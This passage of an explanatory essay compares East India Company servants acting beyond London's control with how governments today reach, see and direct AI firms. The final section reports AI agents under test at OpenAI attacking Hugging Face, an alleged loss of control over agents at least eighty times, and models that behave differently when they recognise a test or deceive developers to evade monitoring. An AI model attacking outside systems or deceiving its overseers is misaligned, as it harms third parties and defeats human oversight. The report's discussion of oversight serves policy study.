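| Salary and £300 a year from private trade | £3,200 | £1,067 | No |
| Salary and private trade, but dismissal takes two years to arrive | £2,560 | £853 | No |

To deter a servant by salary alone, the Company would have to pay him more than £150 a year above what he could earn elsewhere. Allowing him to trade privately has the same effect and requires no extra wages, but the trade takes some of his attention and uses the Company's resources.

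Delay weakens the deterrent only slightly in this example. A two-year wait reduces the penalty by a fifth, and the remainder is still more than the £500. So a slow punishment can deter a servant who has many profitable years ahead of him, but not one who is about to retire or who can make his fortune with a single decision. After Plassey, servants had many such decisions to sell. The prosecution at Warren Hastings's trial alleged that in the 1760s the council in Calcutta took about £220,000 from a candidate for the post of deputy to the nawab. Even a £20,000 share of such a bribe would be nearly nineteen times the expected loss of the private trader in the table. The directors added strict clauses against presents to their servants' contracts in that decade, but a servant could gain far more from a bribe of that size than he could lose by being dismissed.

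William Bolts made £90,000 from private trade in Bengal in six years and defied the authorities there for two years. He was already rich when they deported him, and after losing his place with the Company he continued his career by setting up rival trading posts in Asia under Austrian protection.

The directors had some power over servants who came home, because their goods and accounts passed through the Company's hands. British History Online's *East Indies*, a calendar of early records, includes a February 1634 petition from Nicholas Brethers, a ship's surgeon who wanted to settle his account. The Company fined him £20 for private trade and other misdemeanours before it would hand over his goods. The Company could also go to court, and the directors had a standing committee for lawsuits. But a man who had made money in India could afford lawyers too. Bolts used the English courts to ruin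 Harry Verelst, a former governor of Bengal.

### Family networks

Hejeebu explains why servants did the Company's work. Veevers focuses on who held power, and finds that London was losing it between about 1650 and 1750, before the conquest of Bengal. He attributes much of this loss to the family networks that servants built across Asia and back to Europe. Servants could use these networks, which carried goods, news and people, to pursue their own political aims.

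On the west coast of Sumatra, the directors tried to create institutions to check private interests. They had to rely on the servants there to build and run these institutions, even though the institutions threatened the servants' own interests. The servants used the authority London had given them for their own benefit.

Both accounts could well be true. A servant might buy good cloth for the Company to keep his post, and also use the post to build his own following. Private trade would then have made him a better merchant but a less obedient subordinate. His relatives could also weaken the threat of dismissal, especially if they had influence in London. Veevers describes how Clive used his kinship network to assert control over the Court of Directors and shape its policies to suit his interests in Bengal. The directors could not dismiss a servant who had that kind of control over them,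 however fast the mail travelled.

### What Parliament added

The Regulating Act of 1773 created the post of governor-general, first held by Hastings, and gave him a council of four whose majority could outvote him. It also provided for a court of royal judges in Calcutta and required the directors to give ministers copies of letters from India about revenue, civil and military business. This improved the government's information, but the letters still took just as long to arrive. The council was a more promising check because its members were in India and could object before the governor-general acted.

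Three of the four councillors came out from England and opposed Hastings on almost everything. In 1775 Nandakumar, a former high official of the nawab's, accused Hastings before the council of taking bribes. Within months the new court tried Nandakumar for an old forgery and had him hanged. Historians still argue over whether Hastings was involved, but the execution probably discouraged other Indians from coming forward. After one of the hostile councillors died in 1776, Hastings had the casting vote. Philips calls the Act an almost complete failure.

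It also did not make dismissal easier. The Commons censured Hastings in 1782 and wanted him recalled. The directors agreed, but the shareholders, who could still overturn the directors' decisions, kept him in his post.

The India Act of 1784 took that power away from the shareholders whenever the directors and the new Board of Control agreed. The Board read the directors' draft dispatches and made any changes in red ink. If the directors refused to send the altered version, the Board could ask the court of King's Bench to make them. It could also send secret orders to India through a committee of no more than three directors.

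The Act forbade the governor-general and his council to start a war without authority from London, unless an enemy had already attacked or was preparing to. An exception like this was unavoidable when a reply took a year, but it let the governor-general, whom the rule was supposed to restrain, judge how great the danger was.

Between 1793 and 1830 the Company sent the Board 7,978 official drafts, and Philips reports that the Board altered only a small share of them. That share understates the Board's influence, because the real bargaining took place earlier, over an unofficial draft. The Company rarely took less than six months to gather the papers and write this draft, and the Board usually kept it for another three or four. London could spend nine or ten months on a reply before the official procedure began, about as long as a letter and its answer spent at sea. By 1807 there were two years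 of arrears. The Act gave ministers better information and a real say in the Company's orders, but it also meant that London took longer to reply.

In August 1829 the directors' chairmen wrote to Lord Ellenborough, then president of the Board, that the system was a "Government of checks" and that a check "must always be purchased at the expense of delay". They admitted that, except on general policy and personal cases, their instructions rarely reached India in time to be acted on. They still thought it worth judging what their servants had done, because each judgement would guide the servants in future. Ellenborough made some changes to the procedure that helped to speed up replies. As governor-general a dozen years later, he approved Napier's advance into Sind.

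### The trial of Warren Hastings

Hastings came home in 1785. According to the *Memoirs of Warren Hastings*, on 17 February 1786 Edmund Burke had the 1782 censure read out in the Commons, then moved for copies of Hastings's recent correspondence with the directors. The Company's habit of putting everything in writing made a prosecution possible. Burke's charges eventually ran to twenty-two articles, which Bunk, a history website, describes as ranging from bribery to the theft of orphans' land and the mistreatment of peasants.

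Hastings and his accusers disagreed about how much freedom a governor so far from home was entitled to. Burke argued in his closing speech that, whether or not Hastings's powers in India were sovereign, he was a servant of the Company and had to obey its orders at all times, particularly where he had signed special covenants.

Hastings's trial opened before the House of Lords in 1788, and the Lords acquitted him in April 1795, twenty years after Nandakumar's accusation. Even a conviction would have come too late for most of the people he had allegedly wronged. Seven years on trial was a severe penalty for an innocent man, and it may have made some later governors more careful. It did not deter Lord Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798. By 1804 his activities had generated so much correspondence that the Examiner's office had to hire more staff.

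## Was distance the cause of their independence, and did the telegraph end it?

The Company's history cannot show how its servants would have behaved if London could have reached them within a day, because the Crown took over its territories seven years before the first telegraph line to India opened. Later empires are a better test because the telegraph spread unevenly. For several decades, a government might reach one frontier within hours and another only by ship or on horseback.

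### A count of conquests

*Inadvertent Expansion*, by the political scientist Nicholas Anderson, covers 258 cases in which a great power took territory between 1816 and 2014. In each case, the power used coercion and meant to keep the territory, which was foreign and either inhabited or claimed by other people. These criteria exclude failed conquests, as well as cases like the American purchase of Alaska.

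For each case he tried to find out who had given the order. He classed an acquisition as intentional if the head of government or the foreign, defence or colonial minister had approved it in advance, and as inadvertent, meaning unauthorised, if one primary source or two secondary sources indicated that none of them had. This was slow work because historians often write that "Russia" or "the British Empire" took a place without saying who decided to.

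Of the 251 cases he could classify, 55 (22%) were unauthorised. Britain had 20 of these and France 19. The East India Company's governments and armies were responsible for seven of the British cases, from the Maratha lands in 1818 to Lower Burma in 1852. He did not count approval from Calcutta as approval from London, so the list includes Sind even though the governor-general favoured taking it.

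Anderson then checked whether each territory had a telegraph station connected to the world network when the power took it. These are the numbers that follow from his totals:

| | Unauthorised | Approved by the capital | Share unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 10 | 121 | 8% |
| No station | 45 | 75 | 38% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 30 percentage points. But territories with a telegraph differed from the rest in other ways too. Powers generally took them later, for instance, when ministries at home may also have been better organised. Anderson therefore estimated the effect of several things at once:

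chance of being unauthorised = constant − 0.234 × telegraph − 0.140 × risk − 0.001 × year − 0.00000 × kilometres + other terms

Telegraph is 1 if the territory had a station and 0 otherwise. Risk is 1 if taking the territory threatened trouble with another great power or a strong regional one. The other terms cover whether the acquisition was part of a wider war, whether the power used diplomacy or force, and how strong, democratic and well informed its government was. With the other variables held constant, the chance that nobody in the capital had approved the acquisition was 23 percentage points lower if the territory had a telegraph station. The book calls this "23 percent", but the figure is in percentage points. The standard error is 7.4 points, so the true difference could plausibly be between about 9 and 38 points.

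The result held when he used a different statistical model, and when he controlled for each great power and each region in turn. But the result for risk lost its statistical significance when he controlled for sub-Saharan Africa, where 24 of the 55 unauthorised cases took place.

### Miles and messages

Unauthorised acquisitions were an average of 7,040 kilometres from the capital, compared with 5,519 for the others. But after controlling for the telegraph and the other factors, distance makes no significant difference.

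This matters for the Company because, in the age of sail, remote places also got their messages slowly, so the effects of remoteness and slow communication could not be separated. Remoteness might make officials independent for other reasons, since distant stations may attract adventurers and ministers may take little interest in them. If those reasons were the whole explanation, a telegraph station should have made little difference to a place 7,000 kilometres away. It seems to have made a considerable difference, which suggests that slow communication caused much of the harm people attribute to distance.

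The evidence that distance alone has no effect is weaker. The estimate's margin of error is roughly two percentage points per thousand kilometres. London and Calcutta are about eight thousand kilometres apart, so the estimate would not rule out an effect of about fifteen points in either direction.

Kilometres are also a poor guide to how long a letter took. When the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur region to Russia without orders in 1850, a message from St Petersburg and its reply took at least five months. London was further from Bombay than St Petersburg was from the Amur, but steamers had already cut the round trip to two or three months. News of Andrew Jackson's attack on a Spanish fort in Florida on 6 April 1818 reached Washington, about 1,200 kilometres away, on 4 May. Message travel times would test the argument about response time better than either kilometres or the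 presence of a telegraph station.

### What the count leaves out

The data begin in 1816, so they don't cover Clive, Hastings or anything else from the eighteenth century, when the Company became a ruler. It is reasonable to suppose that slow messages had the same effect in 1765 as in 1843, but we can't confirm it from these data.

The exclusion of failures matters more. The figures omit officers who seized a province and then lost it, as well as those whose governments disowned them and gave the land back. *Inadvertent Expansion* explains that such cases often leave little trace in the histories. Without them, the figures cannot show whether the telegraph discouraged officials from acting without permission or helped governments disown them before their gains became permanent. Either would reduce the number of unauthorised conquests that lasted.

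Causation could also run partly the other way. A government that already wanted a territory had a reason to want a telegraph line there, and would later take the territory deliberately. The surviving records may also be biased, because an order sent by telegram usually left a copy in the files, while a minister's hint to a general before he sailed left no record. Some of the early cases may therefore look more independent than they were. These problems seem unlikely to account for the whole 23-point difference, but they are a reason not to treat it as the exact effect of laying a cable.

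Capitals had approved 75 of the 120 acquisitions even without a telegraph. Slow messages gave officials the chance to act without approval, but most expansion did not depend on their doing so.

The notes to *Inadvertent Expansion* list the ten unauthorised cases where there was a telegraph. Six involved German possessions that Britain, France and Japan took during the First World War. Togoland is counted twice, once for Britain and once for France, and Japan has three cases for neighbouring groups of Pacific islands. The commanders were already at war with Germany and probably did not expect a reprimand for taking its colonies. Three of the other four cases were British acquisitions in Malaya and Borneo and a French one in Morocco.

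The tenth, Manchuria, is harder to explain away. The Kwantung Army, the Japanese force stationed there, invaded in September 1931 without the government's authority, even though Tokyo could communicate well with its commanders. *Inadvertent Expansion* attributes the loss of control to the army's independence from civilian ministers. The affair brought down one prime minister, and assassins later killed his successor. By March 1932 Japan had decided to keep the territory.

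In smaller states, generals with radios and telephones can still ignore the people they answer to. The book cites data collected by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee suggesting that soldiers may have acted without civilian orders in about one in five attempted conquests since 1950. In 1983, for example, Nigerian troops under Muhammadu Buhari took several islands in Lake Chad against their president's orders. The one-in-five figure is not comparable with Anderson's 22%, because it includes failed attempts and covers weaker states.

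### Frere and Ripon

Officials who lived through the change thought the telegraph mattered. In November 1878 the colonial secretary, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, was worried about Sir Bartle Frere, the high commissioner in southern Africa. Frere wanted to break the power of the Zulu kingdom, but the cabinet did not want a war. In a letter quoted in *Inadvertent Expansion*, Hicks Beach told the prime minister, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph," and added in brackets that he did not know that he could with one.

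Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, mentions telegrams that Hicks Beach sent Frere on 5 and 18 October. But the telegraph cable went only as far as the Atlantic islands, and steamers carried messages the rest of the way to the Cape. A direct line to southern Africa did not open until the end of 1879.

Frere gave the Zulu king an ultimatum on 11 December 1878, and British troops invaded a month later. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach told the Commons that a dispatch Frere had written on 10 December reached him on about 15 January and that he answered it on the 23rd. By then the war had been going on for twelve days, and the Zulus had destroyed a British column at Isandlwana. If the answer took as long to arrive as the dispatch had, Frere would have received it at the end of February, eighty days after he wrote. The war had started thirty-two days after he wrote, so the reply would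 have taken 2.5 times as long as he needed to start it, very close to the ratio for Napier in Sind.

A slow post could also be politically convenient. In March 1879 Joseph Chamberlain, then an opposition member of Parliament, asked Hicks Beach why Frere had started the war without the government's assent. Hicks Beach had complained in private that he could not control Frere, but in Parliament he was "not quite prepared to endorse" Chamberlain's description, according to Hansard. He had good reasons to say both things, so his letter is better evidence that communication was slow than that faster communication would have stopped the war.

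Lord Ripon, who served the Crown as viceroy of India from 1880 to 1884, did hold back. His father was the Lord Ripon whose letter about Sind had left London fifteen weeks after Napier's victory. In 1884 Allan Octavian Hume, a retired official who would soon help found the Indian National Congress, suggested that the viceroy openly discuss more representative government. Ripon replied that if he had committed himself, "I should probably have been recalled [to London] by telegraph", according to an article in The Hindu by the historian Dinyar Patel.

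Ripon may have been exaggerating, and he was explaining himself to a man he had disappointed. But his worry makes sense, because unlike a governor-general in the age of sail, he could expect to lose his post within days, before a promise of reform had changed anything. Patel argues that the telegraph reduced the freedom of progressive officials to challenge the way Britain ran India.

### Officials still wrote the reports

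The telegraph could carry only what someone chose to send. *Inadvertent Expansion* quotes a historian of Russian Central Asia who attributed the real power of local officers to "their monopoly of information". Ministers in St Petersburg found it hard to resist an officer's arguments for attacking a town when everything they knew about it came from him. Telegraphing his report would only have brought them the same arguments sooner.

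The telegraph also did not reach many places where officers were acting on their own. Companies laid cables quickly between ports in the late nineteenth century, but the interior was much harder to connect. Even when an order did reach an officer, he could ignore it. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, the French general who fought a long war in Algeria, recommended burning instructions to avoid the temptation of reading them.

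London did gain some new sources of news. Reuters opened an office in Bombay in 1866, and by the early twentieth century it handled almost all the news between India and the rest of the world. Headrick notes that it received a special subsidy to supply news to the India Office, the British government department for India, and also distributed the department's press releases. Reuters therefore gave ministers information that had not passed through the viceroy's staff, but it had close ties to the governments in both London and India.

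Indians tried to provide a more independent source of news. In 1885 Hume and political leaders in Bombay, Madras and Calcutta discussed an Indian Telegraph Union, which would wire news from an Indian point of view directly to London. It soon collapsed for lack of money, according to The Hindu. In principle, anyone could telegraph a complaint about an official to London the same day, but few could afford to.

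### The Jameson Raid

Ten years later, men from another chartered company, the British South Africa Company, launched a raid to overthrow a government while London was within reach by cable. The company had received its charter in 1889, and its managing director, Cecil Rhodes, was also prime minister of the Cape Colony. It had already taken the territory that became Rhodesia without prior approval from London. Anderson's fifty-five include that acquisition but not the raid, because the raid failed.

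In 1895 Rhodes targeted the Transvaal, a Boer republic with enormous gold mines. Many of the miners and businessmen in Johannesburg were British, and they paid heavy taxes but had little prospect of a vote. Rhodes and his associates planned an uprising there. Leander Starr Jameson, who administered Rhodesia for the company, would ride in from the border to support it, supposedly to protect the women and children. The British high commissioner at the Cape would then step in and arrange a settlement.

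Joseph Chamberlain, who had questioned Hicks Beach about Frere, was now colonial secretary. In the autumn he transferred a strip of land on the Transvaal's border to the company, officially to protect the building of a railway. Jameson assembled his men there. Chamberlain expected a rising and told the prime minister on 26 December that one was likely within days. The later inquiry failed to settle whether he also knew what Jameson's force was for.

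The telegraph worked well in the last days before the raid. The plotters in Johannesburg were not ready and had quarrelled, partly over whether to fly the British flag. They wired Jameson to wait, wording the message as if they were company promoters postponing a share issue, and sent two officers to repeat it in person. On Saturday 28 December he telegraphed the company's office in Cape Town that he would leave the next evening unless he was definitely told not to. On Sunday Rhodes drafted a reply forbidding him to move, but it never got through, and it is unclear how hard Rhodes tried to send it. Jameson set out that evening with about five hundred men. They cut the telegraph wire to the Cape but not the one to Pretoria, the Boer capital, so President Kruger's government knew about them by the next morning.

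On the day Jameson left, Chamberlain cabled the high commissioner, Sir Hercules Robinson, to say that somebody had suggested the company might send its police across the border. He thought this improbable, but said he would act against the company under its charter if it happened, and told Robinson to remind Rhodes of this if necessary. Such a warning a week earlier might have stopped the raid. Robinson's secretary, Sir Graham Bower, had known of the plan for some time and had kept it from him.

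The government disowned the raid quickly once it was under way. Robinson ordered Jameson back on 30 December, and the next day, with Chamberlain's backing, he issued a proclamation telling British subjects not to help Jameson. London had taken about two days to do what had taken months in Clive's time. Jameson needed four or five days to reach Johannesburg, so the government responded in about half the time he needed.

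By the definition used for Clive and Napier, London should have been in control. But when messengers on horseback caught up with Jameson and delivered Robinson's order to return, he ignored it and kept going. Boer riflemen surrounded his column at Doornkop, a few miles short of Johannesburg, and he surrendered on 2 January 1896. The speed of the cable had made little difference to him. It probably did discourage people in Johannesburg from joining in, because they learned within two days that the British government would not help them.

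The telegraph let London repudiate the raid in time, but it doesn't fully explain the raid's defeat, because London also had reasons to repudiate it. The rising in Johannesburg had hardly begun, and Jameson looked unlikely to win. Germany was friendly to the Transvaal, and the Kaiser congratulated Kruger on 3 January. On Anderson's theory, the risk of conflict with a power like Germany makes a government refuse what its people abroad have taken. If Jameson had reached Johannesburg and found it in British hands, Chamberlain would have faced a much harder decision.

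A House of Commons committee investigated in 1897. It blamed Rhodes, who had deceived both the high commissioner and his own ministers in the Cape. The committee, which included Chamberlain, also concluded that nobody at the Colonial Office had received information that should have alerted them to the plot.

During 1895 the company's representatives in London had sent Rhodes telegrams about their dealings with the Colonial Office. Rhodes's solicitor, Bourchier Hawksley, had copies of several that the committee wanted, but he refused to produce them. The committee could have asked the House to punish him but let the matter drop. Chamberlain had read the telegrams the year before, when Hawksley lent them to him.

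Rutherfoord Harris, the company's secretary in South Africa, told the committee that he had made a "guarded allusion" to the plan when he met Chamberlain in August 1895. Chamberlain denied having understood any such thing. The committee did see a December telegram in which Flora Shaw, the colonial editor of The Times, assured Rhodes that Chamberlain wanted him to act immediately. She testified that she had inferred this from an official's casual remark. The missing telegrams might not have settled the matter, since their writers had an interest in making Rhodes believe that the government backed him. Chamberlain's private papers, which historians read decades later, make his innocence harder to believe. In mid-December, as a dispute with the United States over Venezuela was developing, he told his senior official that the rising should either come at once or wait for a year or two.

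Chamberlain could have cabled Robinson in October to ask why the company was collecting troops on the border. He seems to have preferred not to know officially, perhaps because a successful rising would have suited him. Ministers had once been kept ignorant by the slow post, but by 1895 they had to avoid asking if they wanted to stay that way.

The penalties were mild. A London court sentenced Jameson to fifteen months in prison, of which he served about four, and in 1904 he became prime minister of the Cape. Rhodes resigned as prime minister and left the company's board, but had rejoined it by 1898. The company lost control of its armed police but kept its charter.

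### Independence by right

The East India Company's charter may have contributed more to its independence than slow mail did. The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company was a kind of government well before Plassey, with its own ideas about law, subjects and authority. On this view, it acted independently because it believed it was entitled to.

Much in the early records supports him. In 1683 the Company took an unlicensed trader, Thomas Sandys, to court for planning a voyage to Asia. It argued that the Company, not the Crown, maintained the forts and diplomacy that made the trade possible. It won, although the judgment held that its authority came from the king. In 1689 the directors told their council in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India". They also instructed the Company's servants to obtain Mughal grants in the name of the Company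 alone, not the English nation, which gave it a second source of authority that Parliament did not control.

Swati Srivastava's *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) puts the decisive change later. She examined records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Because people at the time did not use the word "sovereignty" consistently, she looked for the language of rights. She finds that the Company had treated its powers as a privilege delegated by the state, but increasingly claimed them as its own after the conquest of Bengal. The directors appealed to their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" when they petitioned Parliament against a rival company in 1698, but only to their rights when they petitioned against Lord North's reforms in the early 1770s.

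She attributes this change to war. Each peace settlement obliged the Company to tell Indian rulers, the French and the Dutch what it owned and on whose authority. In 1769 Clive told Parliament that the Company were "sovereigns of a rich, populous, fruitful country". That year the Crown had to ask the directors to give the commander of a royal ship a vote on the Company's councils in India. The directors refused him a full vote and allowed him a share in decisions about war and peace only when the king's forces were involved.

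The counts of these discussions need careful interpretation, because between 1750 and 1775 the directors talked about their rights most often in 1773, when Parliament was about to take some of them away. People facing a hostile bill naturally talk about their rights, and the directors' lawyers would have advised it whatever the directors believed. The directors also claimed "the benefit of the Law of the Land", which a sovereign would not normally ask for. The argument is more convincing about Hastings, who maintained that his authority over Benares came from Mughal law and custom, not from any British Act.

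The claim to sovereignty explains a good deal about the upper link, between Parliament and the directors, while distance explains very little. In 1767 the directors argued that the public had no right to a share of Bengal's revenue. The Company then paid the state £400,000 a year, and Parliament did not settle who owned the province.

It explains less about the men overseas. Officers and officials with no charter made most of the unauthorised conquests in Anderson's list. The Russian general Mikhail Cherniaev took Tashkent in 1865 as a soldier of the tsar, and Napier held a commission from the queen. A claim to sovereignty in London did not make the company's servants obey the directors, either. The directors fought hardest to keep the power to appoint their own people in India, and Srivastava herself connects this with distance, since an exchange of letters took ten months. A war could begin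 and end in that time, so whoever chose the governor had more influence over it than whoever wrote his instructions.

The order of events also helps separate the two explanations. The Company's claims grew in the 1760s although its letters were no slower than before, so conquest and revenue explain the growth much better than distance does. Parliament then won the argument while letters still went by sea. It resolved in 1773 that the Company's military and civil powers belonged to the state, and in 1813 it wrote the Crown's sovereignty over the Company's territories into law. This settled who had the right to give orders in India but did not make the orders arrive any sooner, and Napier marched on Hyderabad thirty years later.

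## What can governments see of AI firms today?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached OpenAI easily in the autumn of 2026. In September he began investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. He subpoenaed OpenAI later that month and sued it on 16 November. The complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), describes the company's answers as "just a smattering of publicly available information" together with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations.

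Discussions of how closely governments observe AI firms tend to conflate reaching a firm, seeing what it does, and directing it. A government reaches a firm when it can get a message to the people in charge and expect an answer. It sees what the firm does when it learns things the firm did not choose to show it. It directs the firm when it can make the firm stop or do something else. Bonta reached OpenAI easily but complains that he saw very little. He is now trying to direct the company through the courts. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, he wants a judge to order it to test and develop its models safely.

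Better communication helps governments reach firms more than it helps them see what firms are doing. The telegraph did not show London what Rhodes was planning in 1895. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the ability to check an AI firm's work from the authority to stop it. It finds that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. This is true of private evaluators but slightly overstated for governments, since courts can issue injunctions and the European Union can now order a model off its market.

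### Government testers

Two government bodies examine AI models for themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Their staff give a model tasks, such as finding a way into a computer network or answering questions about dangerous biology, and record how well it does. In late 2024 they jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published their own reports.

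Government employees can test a model themselves and record what they find, so they rely much less on the firm's description of it. No director of the East India Company had anything comparable. Firms can also act on the results very quickly. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

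But OpenAI wanted those flaws found. Neither institute can compel a firm to hand over a model, so the firm decides which version the institutes get, how long they have it, and whether the model's safeguards are switched on. A firm that disliked the results could stop cooperating, though it would probably get bad publicity for doing so.

Testing a finished model also misses much of what happens at the firm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise when a firm uses a model internally, often long before the public gets it. Many risks depend on the firm's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, a company that evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, adds that testing the final version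 could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do the deeper work itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

### What the firms have to report

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the most extensive legal powers to examine AI firms. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and fine a firm for misleading answers. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can also tell a firm to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

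The Commission has legal powers both to see what AI firms are doing and to direct them. But it is a host government for the American firms, and its strongest measure is to close its market to a model. This would hurt a firm that wanted to sell in Europe, but it would not stop the firm from training a model in Texas.

The Commission ordinarily learns about AI firms from the documents they send it. A Code of Practice sets out how a firm can show that it complies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the Code and the Act with American laws as they stood in January 2026. They found that a firm must give the Commission a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the main document is a much more general account of the firm's safety procedures.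 The firm must reassess a model when the model's capabilities change materially, but the firm decides what counts as material.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places more requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger firms must publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but also requires developers to register. Kwon and Casper point out that California has no register, so officials there have no list of the firms that should be reporting.

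Each regime also sets deadlines for telling the government that something has gone wrong.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after the firm discovers a critical safety incident |
| California SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
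| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | State government | 72 hours |
| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office | 2 days |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | The Commission's AI Office | 5 days |
| EU Code, death | The Commission's AI Office | 10 days |
| EU Code, other serious harm | The Commission's AI Office | 15 days |

Even the slowest of these is about a tenth of the time a letter from Calcutta spent at sea. But the deadlines limit only part of the delay, because they run from the firm's own knowledge of the incident:

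time to report = time for the firm to notice + time for the firm to tell the government

If the firm takes two months to notice an incident, a 72-hour deadline means the government learns of it after two months and three days. Replacing California's fifteen-day deadline with New York's three-day one would shorten the total delay from seventy-five days to sixty-three.

What governments can see also depends on how the law defines an incident. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but only if this leads to death or injury. The second is loss of control of a model, on the same condition. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which counts even if no one is harmed,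 is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A break-in at another company that injures nobody would therefore be reportable only if it fitted that last description, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. This may be partly why Bonta is relying on older law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, neither of which requires him to show that OpenAI missed a deadline.

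California and New York also have no independent way to check what they receive. Kwon and Casper note that both states ask for summaries of risk, not the evaluation data behind them, and that neither law provides for outside verification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its safety framework under SB 53 and is also designed to meet the European Code. Officials in Sacramento and Brussels can therefore read the same account from OpenAI, which reduces paperwork but gives neither government an independent assessment.

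Kwon and Casper describe the difficulty as circular, because a regulator needs information to know what to ask for, and only oversight could compel a firm to provide it. They contrast this with nuclear power stations, where American regulators have their own inspectors on site with live monitoring data. A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to investigate. In November 2026, Congress was still debating what to require. Reuters reports that one proposal would make developers submit the most powerful models to independent security audits.

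### Demands and informants

Investigators can demand more than the routine reports contain. Tom's Guide noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI laboratories. The FTC can order companies to answer written questions and produce documents, even when it does not suspect a particular breach.

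An earlier inquiry took about a year. In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and its staff published their findings in January 2025. Although the orders could reach the companies in a day, the findings took about as long as a reply from Calcutta did in the age of sail.

A legal demand makes lying dangerous and can bring out documents that a firm would never publish, but the firm's lawyers still search the files and argue over what to withhold. Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents at least eighty times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. His complaint says the true extent of the company's violations is unknown because of its lack of transparency, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,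 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A prosecutor has a strong incentive to say this, but if he is even partly right, California, a large state with a subpoena, could not find out in two months what had happened at a company based there.

Employees can tell officials things that their firm would prefer not to disclose, much as a dissenting councillor in Calcutta could put his objection in the minutes. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law. OpenAI confirms in its *Raising Concerns Policy* that its staff may report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office.

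Employees of AI firms may not feel safe talking to outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. OpenAI disputed this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they are unlikely to have encouraged other employees to talk.

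### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC.

The accord did give the firms a public promise to keep. When OpenAI named its outside assessors in November, it linked them to the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the government that obtained the promise will learn what the assessors find as everyone else does, by reading what they publish.

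### Evaluators inside the firms

The two largest promises came before the accord. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. These evaluators could follow a model through training, question the people who made it, and watch how the company used it.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people who knew of the negotiations, that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. The firms worried that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors, and one idea was to have the firm's employees observe the evaluators at work. Anthropic's position had apparently softened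 by 8 October. Anthropic said the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of anyone's report.

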